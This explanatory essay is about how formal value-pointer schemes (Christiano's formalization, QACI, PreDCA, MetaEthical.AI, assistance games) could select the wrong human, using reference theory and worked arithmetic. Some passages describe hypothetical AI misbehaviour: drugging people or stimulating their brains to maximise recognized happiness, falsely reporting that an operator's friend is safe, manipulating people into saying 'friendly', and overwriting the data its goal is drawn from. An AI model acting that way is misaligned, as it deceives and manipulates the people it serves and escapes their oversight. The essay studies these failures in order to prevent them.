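# How Formal Value Pointers Can Pick Out the Wrong Person

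## What a formal value pointer is, and what it means for it to pick the wrong person

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition that picks out a particular human so that an AI can take its goal from that human's values or judgments. The definition gives a way of finding the person, usually through recorded data about them, and a rule for turning the result into a goal. The idea belongs to a family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity* (Pablo, 2022) defines the term as specifying an AI's values by reference, for example to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing them down. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences", but he denied that it adequately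 solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Why point at a person at all

The argument for pointing to values starts with the problems of trying to list them. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a simple recognizer of happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build an AI that produces as many recognized signs of happiness as it can. The AI would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recognizer. If the designers required real humans, it would do best by drugging them, and if drugs were also forbidden, by directly stimulating the pleasure centers of their brains. Each restriction rules out one method, but the AI still maximizes the number of recognized signs of happiness.

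A person already has all of their values, including those they could never write down. *The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 forum post defending a scheme called QACI, argues that a very capable AI will build a good model of human values whatever its goal is, so its designers "only need to strongly point to them". On this view, it hardly matters that nobody could compute the goal's formal definition, because the AI can reason about what the definition amounts to without running it. A comment under the post offers the analogy that someone who has no idea what a box holds can still refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me".

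According to the post, if the definition misses human values, the AI will notice what the definition does pick out and maximize that. The AI may understand perfectly well whom its designers meant, but Soares argues that this understanding would not motivate it to act on their intent. Similarly, people know that natural selection tied sexual pleasure to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

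A "formal" pointer is applied exactly as written, whatever its writer meant. If you ask a colleague to fetch "the woman at the end bench" when Alice has moved to the middle one, the colleague will probably still fetch Alice, but a formula makes no such correction. It can also keep guiding an AI's choices when nothing seems to fit it. Soares imagines programmers who define diamond by the carbon atoms in their AI's model of physics. The AI then adopts a better model, built from protons, neutrons and electrons, in which the definition no longer picks out any carbon atoms. From then on, its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that it lives in a universe where carbon atoms are fundamental. A definition of a human in terms of neurons or keystrokes could fail in the same way.

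In 2002 work that Soares recounts, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Taken literally, the test required only an oscillation, so the amplified signals passed. The experiment shows that a search can find a gap in a test that the experimenters had not thought of. It did not involve pointing at a person, so it is not evidence of how often a value pointer would have such a gap.

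### The vocabulary of the definitions

Most formal value pointers end in a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The AI then picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. If curing Alice's illness counts for 10 and every other outcome for 0, the AI picks a treatment with a 60% chance of success, which scores 6, over one with a 40% chance, which scores 4.

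Many definitions find the person using description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. A million zeros have a short description because a brief loop prints them, while a record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly needs about a million bits. Infinitely many processes could have produced any finite recording of a human. Preferring short descriptions is one way to choose among them, but it can pick the wrong one. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe itself has a short description, the best specification of someone's behavior may be little more than a description of the universe, which isolates nothing about the human.

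The universal prior is a probability distribution over computable hypotheses that roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight (2^10 = 1,024).

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) discusses a glass beaker that breaks when someone pours in hot acid. The beaker would have survived if the liquid had been cold, but it would still have broken if the liquid had been hot and not acidic. A pointer might use a counterfactual about what Alice would have typed if her screen had shown a different question.

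The general shape of a pointer then fits on two lines. Let D be the recorded data, and let S(c, D) be the score that the pointer's selection rule gives to a candidate c:

r = the candidate c with the highest S(c, D)

U(w) = V(r, w)

Here w is a possible outcome, V is a rule for calculating how much r values w, and U is the AI's utility function. The intended referent is the particular r that a pointer's designers have in mind, meaning a certain person at a certain time and in a certain condition. Some schemes keep several candidates for r and take a weighted average over them. A wrong candidate can then distort the goal even if it has only part of the weight.

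### Three places to go wrong

If the error is at r, the definition selects something other than the intended referent. If it is at V, the definition selects the right person but gets wrong what that person values. If it comes after U, the goal is correct but the AI pursues it badly. Only the first is an error of reference. Soares's sketch of a system that does what its operator means is divided in the same places. Designers mark out part of the AI's world model as the operator, write rules that extract preferences from that part, and add machinery that re-rates outcomes to match those preferences.

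Misreading the right person's values is easy to confuse with picking the wrong person, because misread values can look like a stranger's. In an example from Soares, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well, and spend the savings on the operator. Based on what they can observe, an operator who believes the report may prefer the second option. *The Pointers Problem* describes someone ranking two possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a quiet genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds equally. In both examples, the AI has consulted the right person. Pursuing a goal badly is a separate problem. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* worries that an AI with a sound goal might make a catastrophic mistake before it is smart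 enough to understand that goal.

These failures need different repairs. If the selection rule has picked Ben instead of the intended person, a better method of extracting preferences only gives a more accurate account of Ben's preferences. Auditors therefore have to check whom the rule picked before they check anything else.

The same commenter also asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lacked the right values or had them and reasoned badly. The poster answered, with 60% confidence, that nearly everyone would converge on much the same values given enough rationality and good enough decision theory. That may be true, but it bears on whom to choose. Choosing badly isn't a reference error either, because a pointer that picks out the tyrant its authors chose has worked correctly.

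### What philosophers know about pointing

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what makes a name refer to one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out two main answers. According to descriptivists, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected that people can talk about Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist, a description that fits many people. A description can also fit only one person, but the wrong one. In his best-known example, Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt proved the theorem that made Kurt Gödel famous, and that Gödel stole the manuscript. "The man who proved the theorem" then picks out Schmidt, even if the speaker means Gödel.

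Kripke also pointed out that a description can pick out a different person in a counterfactual situation, which matters for any pointer that uses counterfactuals. David Cameron might not have called the Brexit referendum, but "the prime minister who called the referendum", applied inside an imagined history, picks out whoever called it there. Now suppose a pointer uses the description "the person who answers the question on this laptop" to define what that person would have answered had the question been about football. If Alice answered the actual question but Ben is the one who answers football questions, the definition picks out Ben instead of Alice, even though the data contain no error. To prevent this, the definition must first fix the referent in the actual world and then use that same person in the counterfactual.

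On the rival, causal answer, somebody names a thing while perceiving it, and later speakers inherit the reference through a chain of communication, whatever they believe about the bearer. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, adds that a name is usually grounded in its bearer again through many later perceptual encounters. A week of recordings looks like this kind of repeated grounding. It also seems to avoid the problem of bad descriptions, since the signal came from Alice no matter what anyone thinks of her.

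But the signal also came from many other things. Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem in 1983 ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Contact with a sample does not determine what it is a sample of. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) illustrates this with Michael Devitt's cat, Nana. The person who names Nana may see only the part of her that peers around a corner, at one moment. The problem is to explain why the name refers to the whole cat, and not to that part or to a time-slice of her (the cat as she was at that moment).

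Devitt and Sterelny replied that the namer must think of the thing under some general category, such as "animal", which makes reference depend partly on description again. Others have tried to explain reference by causation alone. Max Deutsch argues that when someone names an elephant, the creature's being an elephant causes the naming, and its loudness is irrelevant. Papic answers that causal relevance almost never singles out one property. A beaker may break because the liquid in it is hot, but also because of the thickness of the glass, the beaker's shape and the pressure in the room. Having many causes is no problem when explaining a breakage, but a name is useless if it has many referents. Papic's argument is the stronger one, and it applies directly to formal value pointers, so "whatever caused these recordings" does not define a person.

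Picking out the dominant cause does not solve the problem. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Yang (2017) objects in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* that this theory gives unintuitive results both for the qua problem and for cases where the causal source is the wrong one. If software drafts most of the messages sent under Alice's name, their dominant source is the software.

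Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, restates the problem for machine learning. One person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The labels fit the concept "strawberry", but they also fit "whatever the second person takes for a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". The concepts further along the causal chain fit better because they also account for mistakes. If the labeler slips on a banana peel and hits the button while the camera is showing a scarf, no theory of strawberries can explain that label. This is a thought experiment about learned concepts, but any selection rule that scores candidates only by how well they account for D has the same problem, and more data or a better predictor will not remove it.

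When people refer to someone, their intentions settle what their words leave unspecified. A formula contains only what is written into it. For it to pick out a whole living woman, rather than her hands or a single day of her life, its definition has to express that category mathematically.

### Alice, and five questions about her

Suppose a team of engineers wants an AI to serve the values of a researcher, Alice. For a week they film her laboratory, record the sound, log every keystroke on her laptop and scan her brain each day. These files are D. Alice shares the laboratory with Ben, who talks through much of the recording and sometimes types on her laptop. The laptop runs an AI assistant that finishes her sentences and drafts messages for her to send. Somebody could later use the files to build a simulation of her. Once people learn that a powerful AI takes its goal from Alice, some will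 have a reason to threaten, drug or flatter her. The team means the living Alice, free from such pressure, as she was in an ordinary working hour that week.

An auditor who reads the team's formula should put these questions to it:

1. Which agent does it select? Ben and the assistant both left traces in the files, and either might score higher than Alice.
2. Where does Alice end? The rule might return a part of her brain, or Alice together with her laptop, or the whole laboratory as a single source of the recordings.
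3. Which instance of her is it? A simulation might respond just as she would, or it might match the files and respond differently to everything else.
4. In what state does it find her? Alice under threat, or after a month of expert persuasion, is still Alice, but the team did not mean her in that condition.
5. Can the AI take her place? An AI that can write to the files or answer in her name might become the source of its own goal.

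The question about Alice's state is close to the problem of misread values. A formula that points to Alice while someone is threatening her has the wrong referent. If it points to her under ordinary conditions but treats her politeness as consent, the referent is right and the error is in how the formula interprets her.

A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* doubted that people should trust versions of themselves who have been handed "keys to the universe", since values may depend on circumstances. A pointer that gives Alice unlimited time and computing power to reflect changes her circumstances about as much as anyone could. The team has to decide before writing the formula whether the person at the end of that reflection is still the one they mean, because they can't determine this from the recordings.

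## Stating the selection rule: how five schemes pick out a person

The person a pointer picks out depends on its selection rule, S(c, D), which scores each candidate c against the recorded data D. Five published schemes either state such a rule or assume someone has already applied one. Christiano's 2012 formalization, QACI and PreDCA search for the human among a huge number of mathematical objects. MetaEthical.AI and assistance games leave a place in the formula for a human, whom someone outside the formula chooses.

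### What a gap of ten bits does

Four of the five schemes reward short descriptions somewhere in their rules (assistance games are the exception), so the arithmetic of bits comes first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it takes 400 bits to specify Alice and 390 to specify Ben, and that both candidates account equally well for the week of recordings. The universal prior gives each of them a weight of about 2 to the power of minus its length:

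weight of Ben ÷ weight of Alice = 2^−390 ÷ 2^−400 = 2^10 = 1,024

A rule that keeps only the best candidate returns Ben, so Alice has no influence on the goal. A rule that keeps a weighted mixture gives Ben 1,024 parts in 1,025 of the weight, or 99.9%, and Alice the remaining 0.1%.

The totals in this example are unrealistically small. Four hundred bits is 50 characters of plain text, and a working model of a brain would be far longer. But only the difference in length affects the result. If each description filled a warehouse with hard drives and Ben's was ten bits shorter, Ben would still lead by 1,024 to 1.

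More data can change the odds only if one candidate's model predicts the data better than the other's. Suppose Ben's model is slightly worse at predicting what appears on Alice's laptop, and correcting its mistakes takes an extra hundredth of a bit per keystroke. After 1,000 keystrokes the two candidates are level. After 2,000, Alice is ahead by ten bits, and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in her favor.

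The gap also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two languages can differ only by up to a fixed limit, but that limit may be much larger than ten bits. A team could therefore make Alice win instead of lose by switching languages, even with the same data. No program can find the shortest program for every possible output, so in practice people use the shortest description they have found so far. A complete selection rule must therefore specify the language and any approximation used.

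### Fitting a model to brain scans

Christiano published the oldest of the five schemes in April 2012 on the blog Ordinary Ideas. It starts from detailed measurements of a real human. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the scheme defines the person as the simplest system that would match those measurements. In the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, the measurements are brain scans, and a brute-force search looks for a model that explains them. In the notation used earlier:

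r = the shortest program c whose output matches D

The winning program, H, is a mathematical description of a brain. The rest of the definition connects H to an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and their eventual output sets the AI's goal.

An exact match would have to reproduce all the noise in the scanner. Statisticians usually deal with noise by choosing the program with the lowest sum of its length and the number of bits needed to correct its errors. The choice between these two rules belongs in the formula, since they can select different programs.

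One worry about the scheme is that minds are fragile, so a small mistake in the model would ruin it. Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly broken model soon makes predictions that the observations contradict. That is a good answer for mistakes that show up in the recordings, but it doesn't help with a model that reproduces Alice's whole week and then behaves differently from her in conditions nobody recorded. The definition later puts H in conditions quite unlike an ordinary week in a laboratory.

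A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* raised a different problem. Suppose the designers replace the scans with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from a file but practically impossible to reverse. The definition then starts with a brute-force search for the file with this fingerprint, and goes on as before. It still formally picks out the same brain, but an AI that can't break the hash could not use the formula to work out that, for example, torture would score badly. Christiano's essay had claimed that an AI unable to do such reasoning itself could borrow the models that people already have of one another, or simply ask. The commenter objected that the AI might at first have too little computing power to build a usable model of a human even from the scans themselves, and that asking would not help while nobody knows how to formalize what "torture"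 means.

The hash example matters to an auditor because it shows that a rule can select the right person while the AI applying it has no idea who that is. The example also contains a small reference error. The commenter stipulated a hash long enough to rule out collisions, which are cases of two different files with the same hash. No hash shorter than the scans can rule them out completely, because there are more possible files than hashes. An unlimited search would find many files that fit, and the formula would have to specify which one to use.

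The scheme also refers to the person as they were at a particular time. If the living Alice changes her mind a month after the scan, the scheme still refers to Alice as she was when she was scanned. When a reader asked what would happen once humans had significantly changed themselves, Christiano replied that H only starts the process and could later simulate the kinds of minds that people turn into.

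### Finding a question and its answer

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", works without scanning anybody. In its basic form, a user sits at a computer, and the AI's setup program sends over a large file of random text, called the question. The user thinks for a day and sends back a file with an answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that, and its goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different.

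The data are therefore blobs, meaning strings of bits stored on computers. Leake and Persson, who worked out the mathematics at the research organization Orthogonal, use the question and two very large "observations" that help locate the AI in the space of possible universes. One observation dates from before the question, and the other from after it but before the AI's launch. The definition identifies the person only as whatever turns the question into the answer, without mentioning a human.

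The definition finds a blob using pairs of programs, each with a decoder, f, and an encoder, g. The decoder takes a complete state of the world and splits it into the blob and everything else. The encoder puts the two parts back together, or inserts a different blob of the same length. For every possible blob of that length, encoding it into the world and then decoding the result must return the same blob and the same "everything else". For the question on Alice's laptop, a good decoder reads the right stretch of memory at the right moment, and a good encoder changes those bits without changing Alice, Ben or the furniture.

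Many pairs pass the test, so the rule weights them. In words, the weight that a pair gives to a location comes to:

simplicity of (f, g) × weight of the world-state × average over inserted blobs of (shared past ÷ run time)

The "shared past" measures how much history the altered world has in common with the real one, so an encoder that also rewrites Alice's morning gets less weight. Run time is the number of computing steps the two programs take. The "everything else" describes the rest of the universe, and its size is not counted because it would swamp every other difference. Leake and Persson also let separate searches share information and count it only once. A description of how to read a particular laptop's memory out of the laws of physics might be very long, but after one search has included it, the others need only a date and a range of memory addresses.

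The exchange rate between bits and weight is different here from the one in the example of Alice and Ben. One definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest gives each program i, for each number of steps n after which it has produced the object, a contribution of:

1 ÷ (2^|i| × (n + 1))²

where |i| is the program's length in bits. The square is there because the total would otherwise be infinite: there are 2^k bit strings of length k, so all the strings of any one length would together add as much as those of any other. With the square, every extra bit divides the weight by four. If the shortest programs dominate and take equally long, a ten-bit lead is worth 4^10, or about a million to 1, instead of 1,024 to 1. Slowness in f and g costs less. A pair that takes 1,024 times as many steps loses a factor of 1,024, which is the price of only five bits. A team that switched to this definition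 and kept its old calculations of the odds would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Once the rule has located the question, it inserts a new question there and searches the future of the altered world for an answer. To narrow the search, it requires events to occur in a certain order and the answer to carry a signature. It then evaluates the answer as mathematics, which must give a score for each action the AI might take.

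For each location of the question, the definition rescales the scores so that their weights add up to 1. Leake and Persson do this so that a location does not lose influence when its answer is hard to find. But rescaling also preserves the influence of bad locations. If a decoder has found the question in the wrong place, and the only answer there is a faint, accidental match, that answer gets all of the location's influence, just as a clear answer from Alice would.

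### Finding agents that could have prevented the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", starts from the AI's own hypotheses about the universe rather than from a file about a person. These hypotheses are stated in a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, and each covers the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. They describe the world from a bird's-eye view, so the AI appears in them as a physical object, alongside the people who made it.

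The rule first identifies which programs the world is running. For example, the AKS algorithm tests whether a number is prime, and its correct output for 2^82,589,933 − 1 is "true". If the hypothesis implies that the world would look different had the output been "false", something in that world must be running the calculation. The same test applies to a program that represents Alice's decisions.

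Next, the rule has to tell agents from other programs. It does so with a measure of how well a program G serves some candidate utility function U, which here belongs to G and not to the AI:

g(G|U) = −log Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

G* is the policy that G actually follows, meaning its way of choosing an action in each situation. ⌈G⌉ is the boundary that G's inputs and outputs cross, and π is a policy drawn at random. (This g is unrelated to QACI's encoder.) The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as G*. If it were the chance that a random policy does worse, the most capable agents would score close to zero. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and 0 if every random policy does.

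On its own this measure would count almost anything as an agent. A table is superb at being exactly the table that it is. The rule therefore subtracts K(U), the description length of the utility function, and the agency score becomes:

g(G|U) − K(U)

Suppose only one random policy in 2^50 runs a laboratory as well as Alice does, and "a well-run laboratory" takes 30 bits to describe. Her score is 50 − 30 = 20. Suppose also that only one random policy in 2^50 does as well as the table at being in the table's exact state, but that state takes 200 bits to describe. The table's score is 50 − 200 = −150.

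The same quantity decides which utility function to attribute to an agent. PreDCA makes the probability of U proportional to 2^−K(U) divided by the probability in the formula for g. That second probability equals 2^−g, so:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(g(G|U) − K(U))

A ten-point lead in the agency score therefore gives odds of 1,024 to 1, the same as a ten-bit gap in the universal prior.

The agency score depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn, so the formula has to specify this before the score means anything. Suppose the policies are random sequences of N yes-or-no choices, and the utility function is "1 for doing exactly what this program does, 0 for anything else". Only one sequence in 2^N passes, so g equals N, while K(U) is roughly the length of the program. Once N exceeds the number of bits in a description of Alice's brain, this empty goal gives her a positive score that grows with every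 choice she makes. A thermostat scores even higher over the same number of choices because its program is shorter, so the score no longer separates people from appliances. The problem largely disappears if shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. A program of B bits then has about a 2^−B chance of being drawn, so g and K(U) are both about B and the score is roughly zero.

The last step in finding the human is to check which agents are precursors of the AI. An agent is a precursor under a given hypothesis if some policy, had the agent followed it, would have prevented the AI's code from ever running. Alice is a precursor because she could have declined to start the AI. Ben is one too if he could have unplugged the machine. An official who could have denied the laboratory funding is perhaps another. An agent that exists only because of something the AI did cannot qualify. PreDCA also takes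 the person as they were before the AI existed, so nothing the AI later does to Alice changes whose utility function it serves.

The definition may fail when a hypothesis already states that Alice builds the AI, because "Alice does not build the AI" then contradicts the hypothesis. No consistent world is left in which to check whether the code runs, so the test may miss the person it should find. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Alice's decision open and are not much harder to describe. Alternatively, hypotheses this definite may be so complex that their weight is negligible. Neither suggestion comes with a proof.

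Precursors can include animals, earlier AIs and whoever might be simulating the AI's world, so PreDCA has to classify them. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor and ignores irrelevant precursors. From the remaining hypotheses, it infers the humans' utility functions and combines them. A later addition identifies the user as the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. Among the programs that could have produced the user's behavior, PreDCA chooses the one with the highest agency score.

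### Schemes that start with the human in place

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is written as computer code, and its main function takes a model of the world and a set of brains as inputs. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computation and complete low-level causal models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku imagined an oracle that supplies these models, though whole-brain emulations would probably work too.

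Whoever supplies the set of brains therefore identifies the people. If the engineers supply a model of Ben's brain labeled "Alice", the AI will serve Ben even if every later step works perfectly. The engineers must also decide where each brain ends and at what date to model it. The code contains no rule for selecting people, so an auditor must ask how the team compiled the set.

The code does select something within each brain, namely a decision algorithm that describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm's structure has to correspond to the brain's causal processes, and the algorithm should compress the brain's behavior as well as possible. A principle of charity also favors interpretations on which the brain is coherent and rational. The code then uses the chosen algorithm to work out what the person would value by their own standards.

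The code makes this choice based on how the brain would respond to all possible inputs. This is an advantage over fitting a model to recordings, because it rules out an algorithm that agrees with Alice for a week and differs from her afterwards. But the advantage depends on assuming a complete causal model. A team with a week of scans doesn't have one, and to build it they would need a way to choose among models that fit the scans, which is the problem Christiano's search was supposed to solve.

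Assistance games also begin with the human in place. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that the human knows and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it by watching what the human does:

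Pr[θ | actions] ∝ Pr[θ] × Pr[actions | θ]

The candidates here are possible goals. By assumption, the model contains exactly one human and counts every action that arrives through the human's channel as that human's action. This is harmless in an idealized game, but in a laboratory the channel is a keyboard or a camera, and "the human" is in practice whatever drives the observed behavior.

Suppose the robot is working out whether Alice prefers tea or coffee, starts with even odds, and assumes that she orders her favorite 90% of the time. Each coffee order multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by 9. If Ben places three coffee orders on her laptop, the odds reach 729 to 1, even though Alice has never drunk coffee. The calculation is correct, but the orders are evidence about whoever used the laptop, and the designers assumed that was Alice.

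*Superintelligence 21* describes a benefit of this kind of value learning. An AI rewarded for hearing the word "friendly" has a reason to make people say it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue about something hidden, and tricking someone into saying it makes the clue less reliable. The robot can discount Ben's orders in the same way, but only if its model allows that someone other than Alice typed them. Designers can add a variable for who is typing, but they then need a rule for recognizing Alice, which is itself a selection rule.

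### One winner or a weighted mixture

The schemes differ in how much they keep once the scores are in.

| Scheme | What competes | What the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's formalization | Programs that match the measurements | The single simplest program |
| QACI | Possible universes, pairs of programs, world-states | A mixture of universes and pairs, but only the top-scoring world-states for each pair |
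| PreDCA | Hypotheses about the universe, programs that might be the user | A mixture of hypotheses, with the most agent-like program as the user in each |
| MetaEthical.AI | Decision algorithms for each supplied brain | The best algorithm for each brain |
| Assistance games | Possible goals of one assumed human | A mixture of goals |

A mixture is safer than a single-winner rule when the contest is close. If Alice is one bit behind Ben, a mixture gives her a third of the weight, whereas a single-winner rule would ignore her. If she is ten bits behind, the mixture gives her 0.1%, which is hardly better than nothing. The two schemes next to MetaEthical.AI in the table both use mixtures, but they protect against different errors. PreDCA spreads its weight over who the user is, while an assistance game takes the user's identity as given and spreads its weight over what that user wants.

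A mixture also needs a way to combine its members' preferences, and a careless method can give control to a candidate with almost no weight. Suppose Alice has 99.9% of the weight and rates outcomes from 0 to 10, while a rival with 0.1% rates one strange outcome at a million. In a weighted average, that outcome gets 1,000 points from the rival alone, while Alice can add at most 9.99 points to any outcome. Leake and Persson prevent this by limiting every score to the range from 0 to 1. They would then either average the scores or use a bargaining procedure meant to reduce the influence a scoring function can gain through threats. Kosoy also requires some way of putting utility functions on a common scale, and mentions the alternative of a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability.

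QACI's preference for the top-scoring world-states is a deliberate exception to its use of mixtures. Leake and Persson want each pair of programs to pick out the occurrence of a blob that is nearest in time, so that nobody can gain some of the weight by planting more occurrences later. The drawback is that a small change in how the definition scores world-states can move all of a pair's weight from one place to another.

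### The state of the five programmes

Nobody can run any of the three searching schemes as written, and none has yet picked out an actual person. Christiano moved on from the 2012 formalization and later regarded its simplest-model method as mostly superseded. *Superintelligence 21* describes his newer proposal, the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action a human overseer called Hugh would rate most highly after long consideration. This agent doesn't need the brain model, but its designers still have to specify who Hugh is.

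Leake and Persson believed that their formalization of QACI filled in most of the critical details, but some of the remaining ones matter for selection. They list the properties their signature function must have without supplying such a function, and they mark both methods of combining scores as tentative. Readers also complained that the post had plenty of mathematics but little explanation of its purpose, which makes it harder to check independently.

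PreDCA is now called "physicalist superimitation", and its underlying theory has changed. In the original infra-Bayesian physicalism, running an additional program could never make an outcome worse, so the theory could not express a preference that some computation should not happen. That is awkward for a scheme meant to serve humans, who would rather that nobody suffered. A 2025 revision, non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes this restriction and so widens the range of values the theory can represent, but it doesn't supply the missing classifier for precursors. Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science, and warned that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes.

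Ku's code is public, and automated tests covered about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, when *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* appeared. The only part Ku knew to be uncomputable was the description lengths, which Ku proposed to replace with a finite approximation. The rest is computable in principle, but Ku described the amount of computation as "super-duper exponentially exponential". In the discussion of a later talk, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. For selecting a person, though, Ku's design assumes more in one respect, because it starts from a finished brain model, while Christiano's includes a method for looking for one.

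Of the five schemes, only assistance games have a body of experiments behind them. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, in a version with more than 10^400 possible goals. It reduced the number of actions that human players needed to finish their buildings. The result shows that a machine can infer a goal from behavior even with that many possibilities, but it is no evidence that a machine can find the right human, because the experimenters had already specified which player to help.

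## Checking for other people and agents nearby

In PreDCA, a precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing, so many agents qualify. Alice's employer could have cancelled the project. Her grandmother could have stayed childless. A parrot in the laboratory could have bitten through a cable before the launch, and the writing assistant on Alice's laptop, an earlier AI, could have put a fatal bug in the setup code. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a longer statement of the scheme, Kosoy lists other AIs, aliens, animals and people who lived in the past as agents that the AI should not mistake for its user.

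### Who is closest to the AI

Kosoy narrows the field by looking for the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI, which requires a test that coincidence can't pass. If the AI prints "good morning" at nine o'clock and a colleague in another building hears the same words at nine, the two events match although nothing has traveled between them. The rule therefore imagines that the AI outputs random symbols for a while, and asks how much another agent's observations would reveal about them. The measure is called mutual information:

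I(A; O) = uncertainty about A − uncertainty about A that remains after learning O

A is the AI's random output, and O is what the other agent observes. The information they share is measured in bits. A symbol chosen from 32 equally likely ones carries 5 bits. An agent who sees it clearly shares all 5 bits with the AI, and an agent who is looking away shares none. Habit and shared schedules can't make O match random symbols, so any shared information must have come from the AI.

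With that measure, the rule proceeds as follows:

1. Start at the AI's origin, the moment it begins to run, and mark every point in other agents' lives that its outputs can affect. This is the future causal cone.
2. Choose a later time t in the AI's life, and mark every point in other agents' lives that can affect what the AI has observed by then. This is the past causal cone.
3. Keep the agents with a point in both cones. They have received something from the AI and sent something back before t.
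4. Find the smallest t at which any precursor qualifies. That precursor is the nearest one.

Suppose that in the laboratory, Alice reads the first line and the camera catches her reaction two seconds after launch. Ben, across the room, takes four seconds. The employer reads a report at lunch and phones in three hours later. Alice's grandmother is dead, so the AI can't affect her and she never enters the future cone. Three seconds after launch, Alice is the only human in the intersection.

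She isn't the only agent in it, though. The parrot flinches at the flickering screen after half a second. The writing assistant receives the text over a cable and replies within a twentieth of a second, so choosing the user by response speed alone would pick out the assistant.

Kosoy offered the nearest-agent rule only as a first approximation. The more precise version relies on the fact that a user can see every symbol on the display, so the user's observations should share almost as much information with the AI's outputs as possible. The designers fix t at a value where they expect only the user to be in the intersection. If others turn up there anyway, the AI selects the agent that remains in it at the highest threshold of mutual information. Counting only the information that flows from the AI to the agent, this gives:

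r = the precursor c in the intersection at t with the highest I(A; O_c)

### One minute at the terminal

Now suppose the AI prints 1,000 random symbols, or 5,000 bits, in its first minute. The team sets t at 70 seconds to leave ten seconds for a reaction to reach the camera. For simplicity, assume that people take in every symbol while looking at the screen and none while looking elsewhere.

| Candidate | First launch | Second launch |
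|---|---|---|
| Alice | 54 seconds, 900 symbols, 4,500 bits | 18 seconds, 300 symbols, 1,500 bits |
| Ben | 12 seconds, 200 symbols, 1,000 bits | 57 seconds, 950 symbols, 4,750 bits |
| Employer | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first launch, the rule selects Alice by a wide margin. In the second, Alice presses the start key and turns to her notebook while Ben watches the screen out of curiosity, and the rule selects Ben.

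PreDCA uses the AI's early interactions to decide who the user is, then infers that person's values from how they behaved before the AI existed. The week of recordings may improve the AI's picture of Alice, but it doesn't make her the user. Whoever watches the screen in the first minute becomes the user, and the AI infers its goal from that person's whole life up to then, which the team may never have looked at.

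Kosoy's informal description leaves open whether the same threshold applies to the information that flows back from the agent to the AI. If it does, a candidate's score is the smaller of the amounts flowing in each direction. Alice reads in silence during the first launch, so the camera and keyboard pick up only 600 bits about her. Ben talks throughout, and they pick up 800 bits about him. Alice then scores 600 (the smaller of 4,500 and 600) and Ben scores 800 (the smaller of 1,000 and 800), so Ben wins the launch that Alice won when only the flow from the AI to the agent counted. A team has to specify in the formula whether the threshold applies in both directions.

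Mutual information also doesn't measure understanding. A sharp-eyed parrot that stares at the screen for the full minute shares up to 5,000 bits with the AI without reading a word, and the assistant gets all 5,000 over its cable, so both score higher than Alice. The original PreDCA would exclude them with a classifier that separates humans from other precursors, but Kosoy later came to think that PreDCA didn't need a model of human cognition. Without such a model, more depends on the minimum agency score that something needs to count as an agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns in a footnote that designers must set this minimum correctly and make sure that the room contains no other agents, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'". In that film, a scientist steps into a teleporter with a housefly and comes out merged with it.

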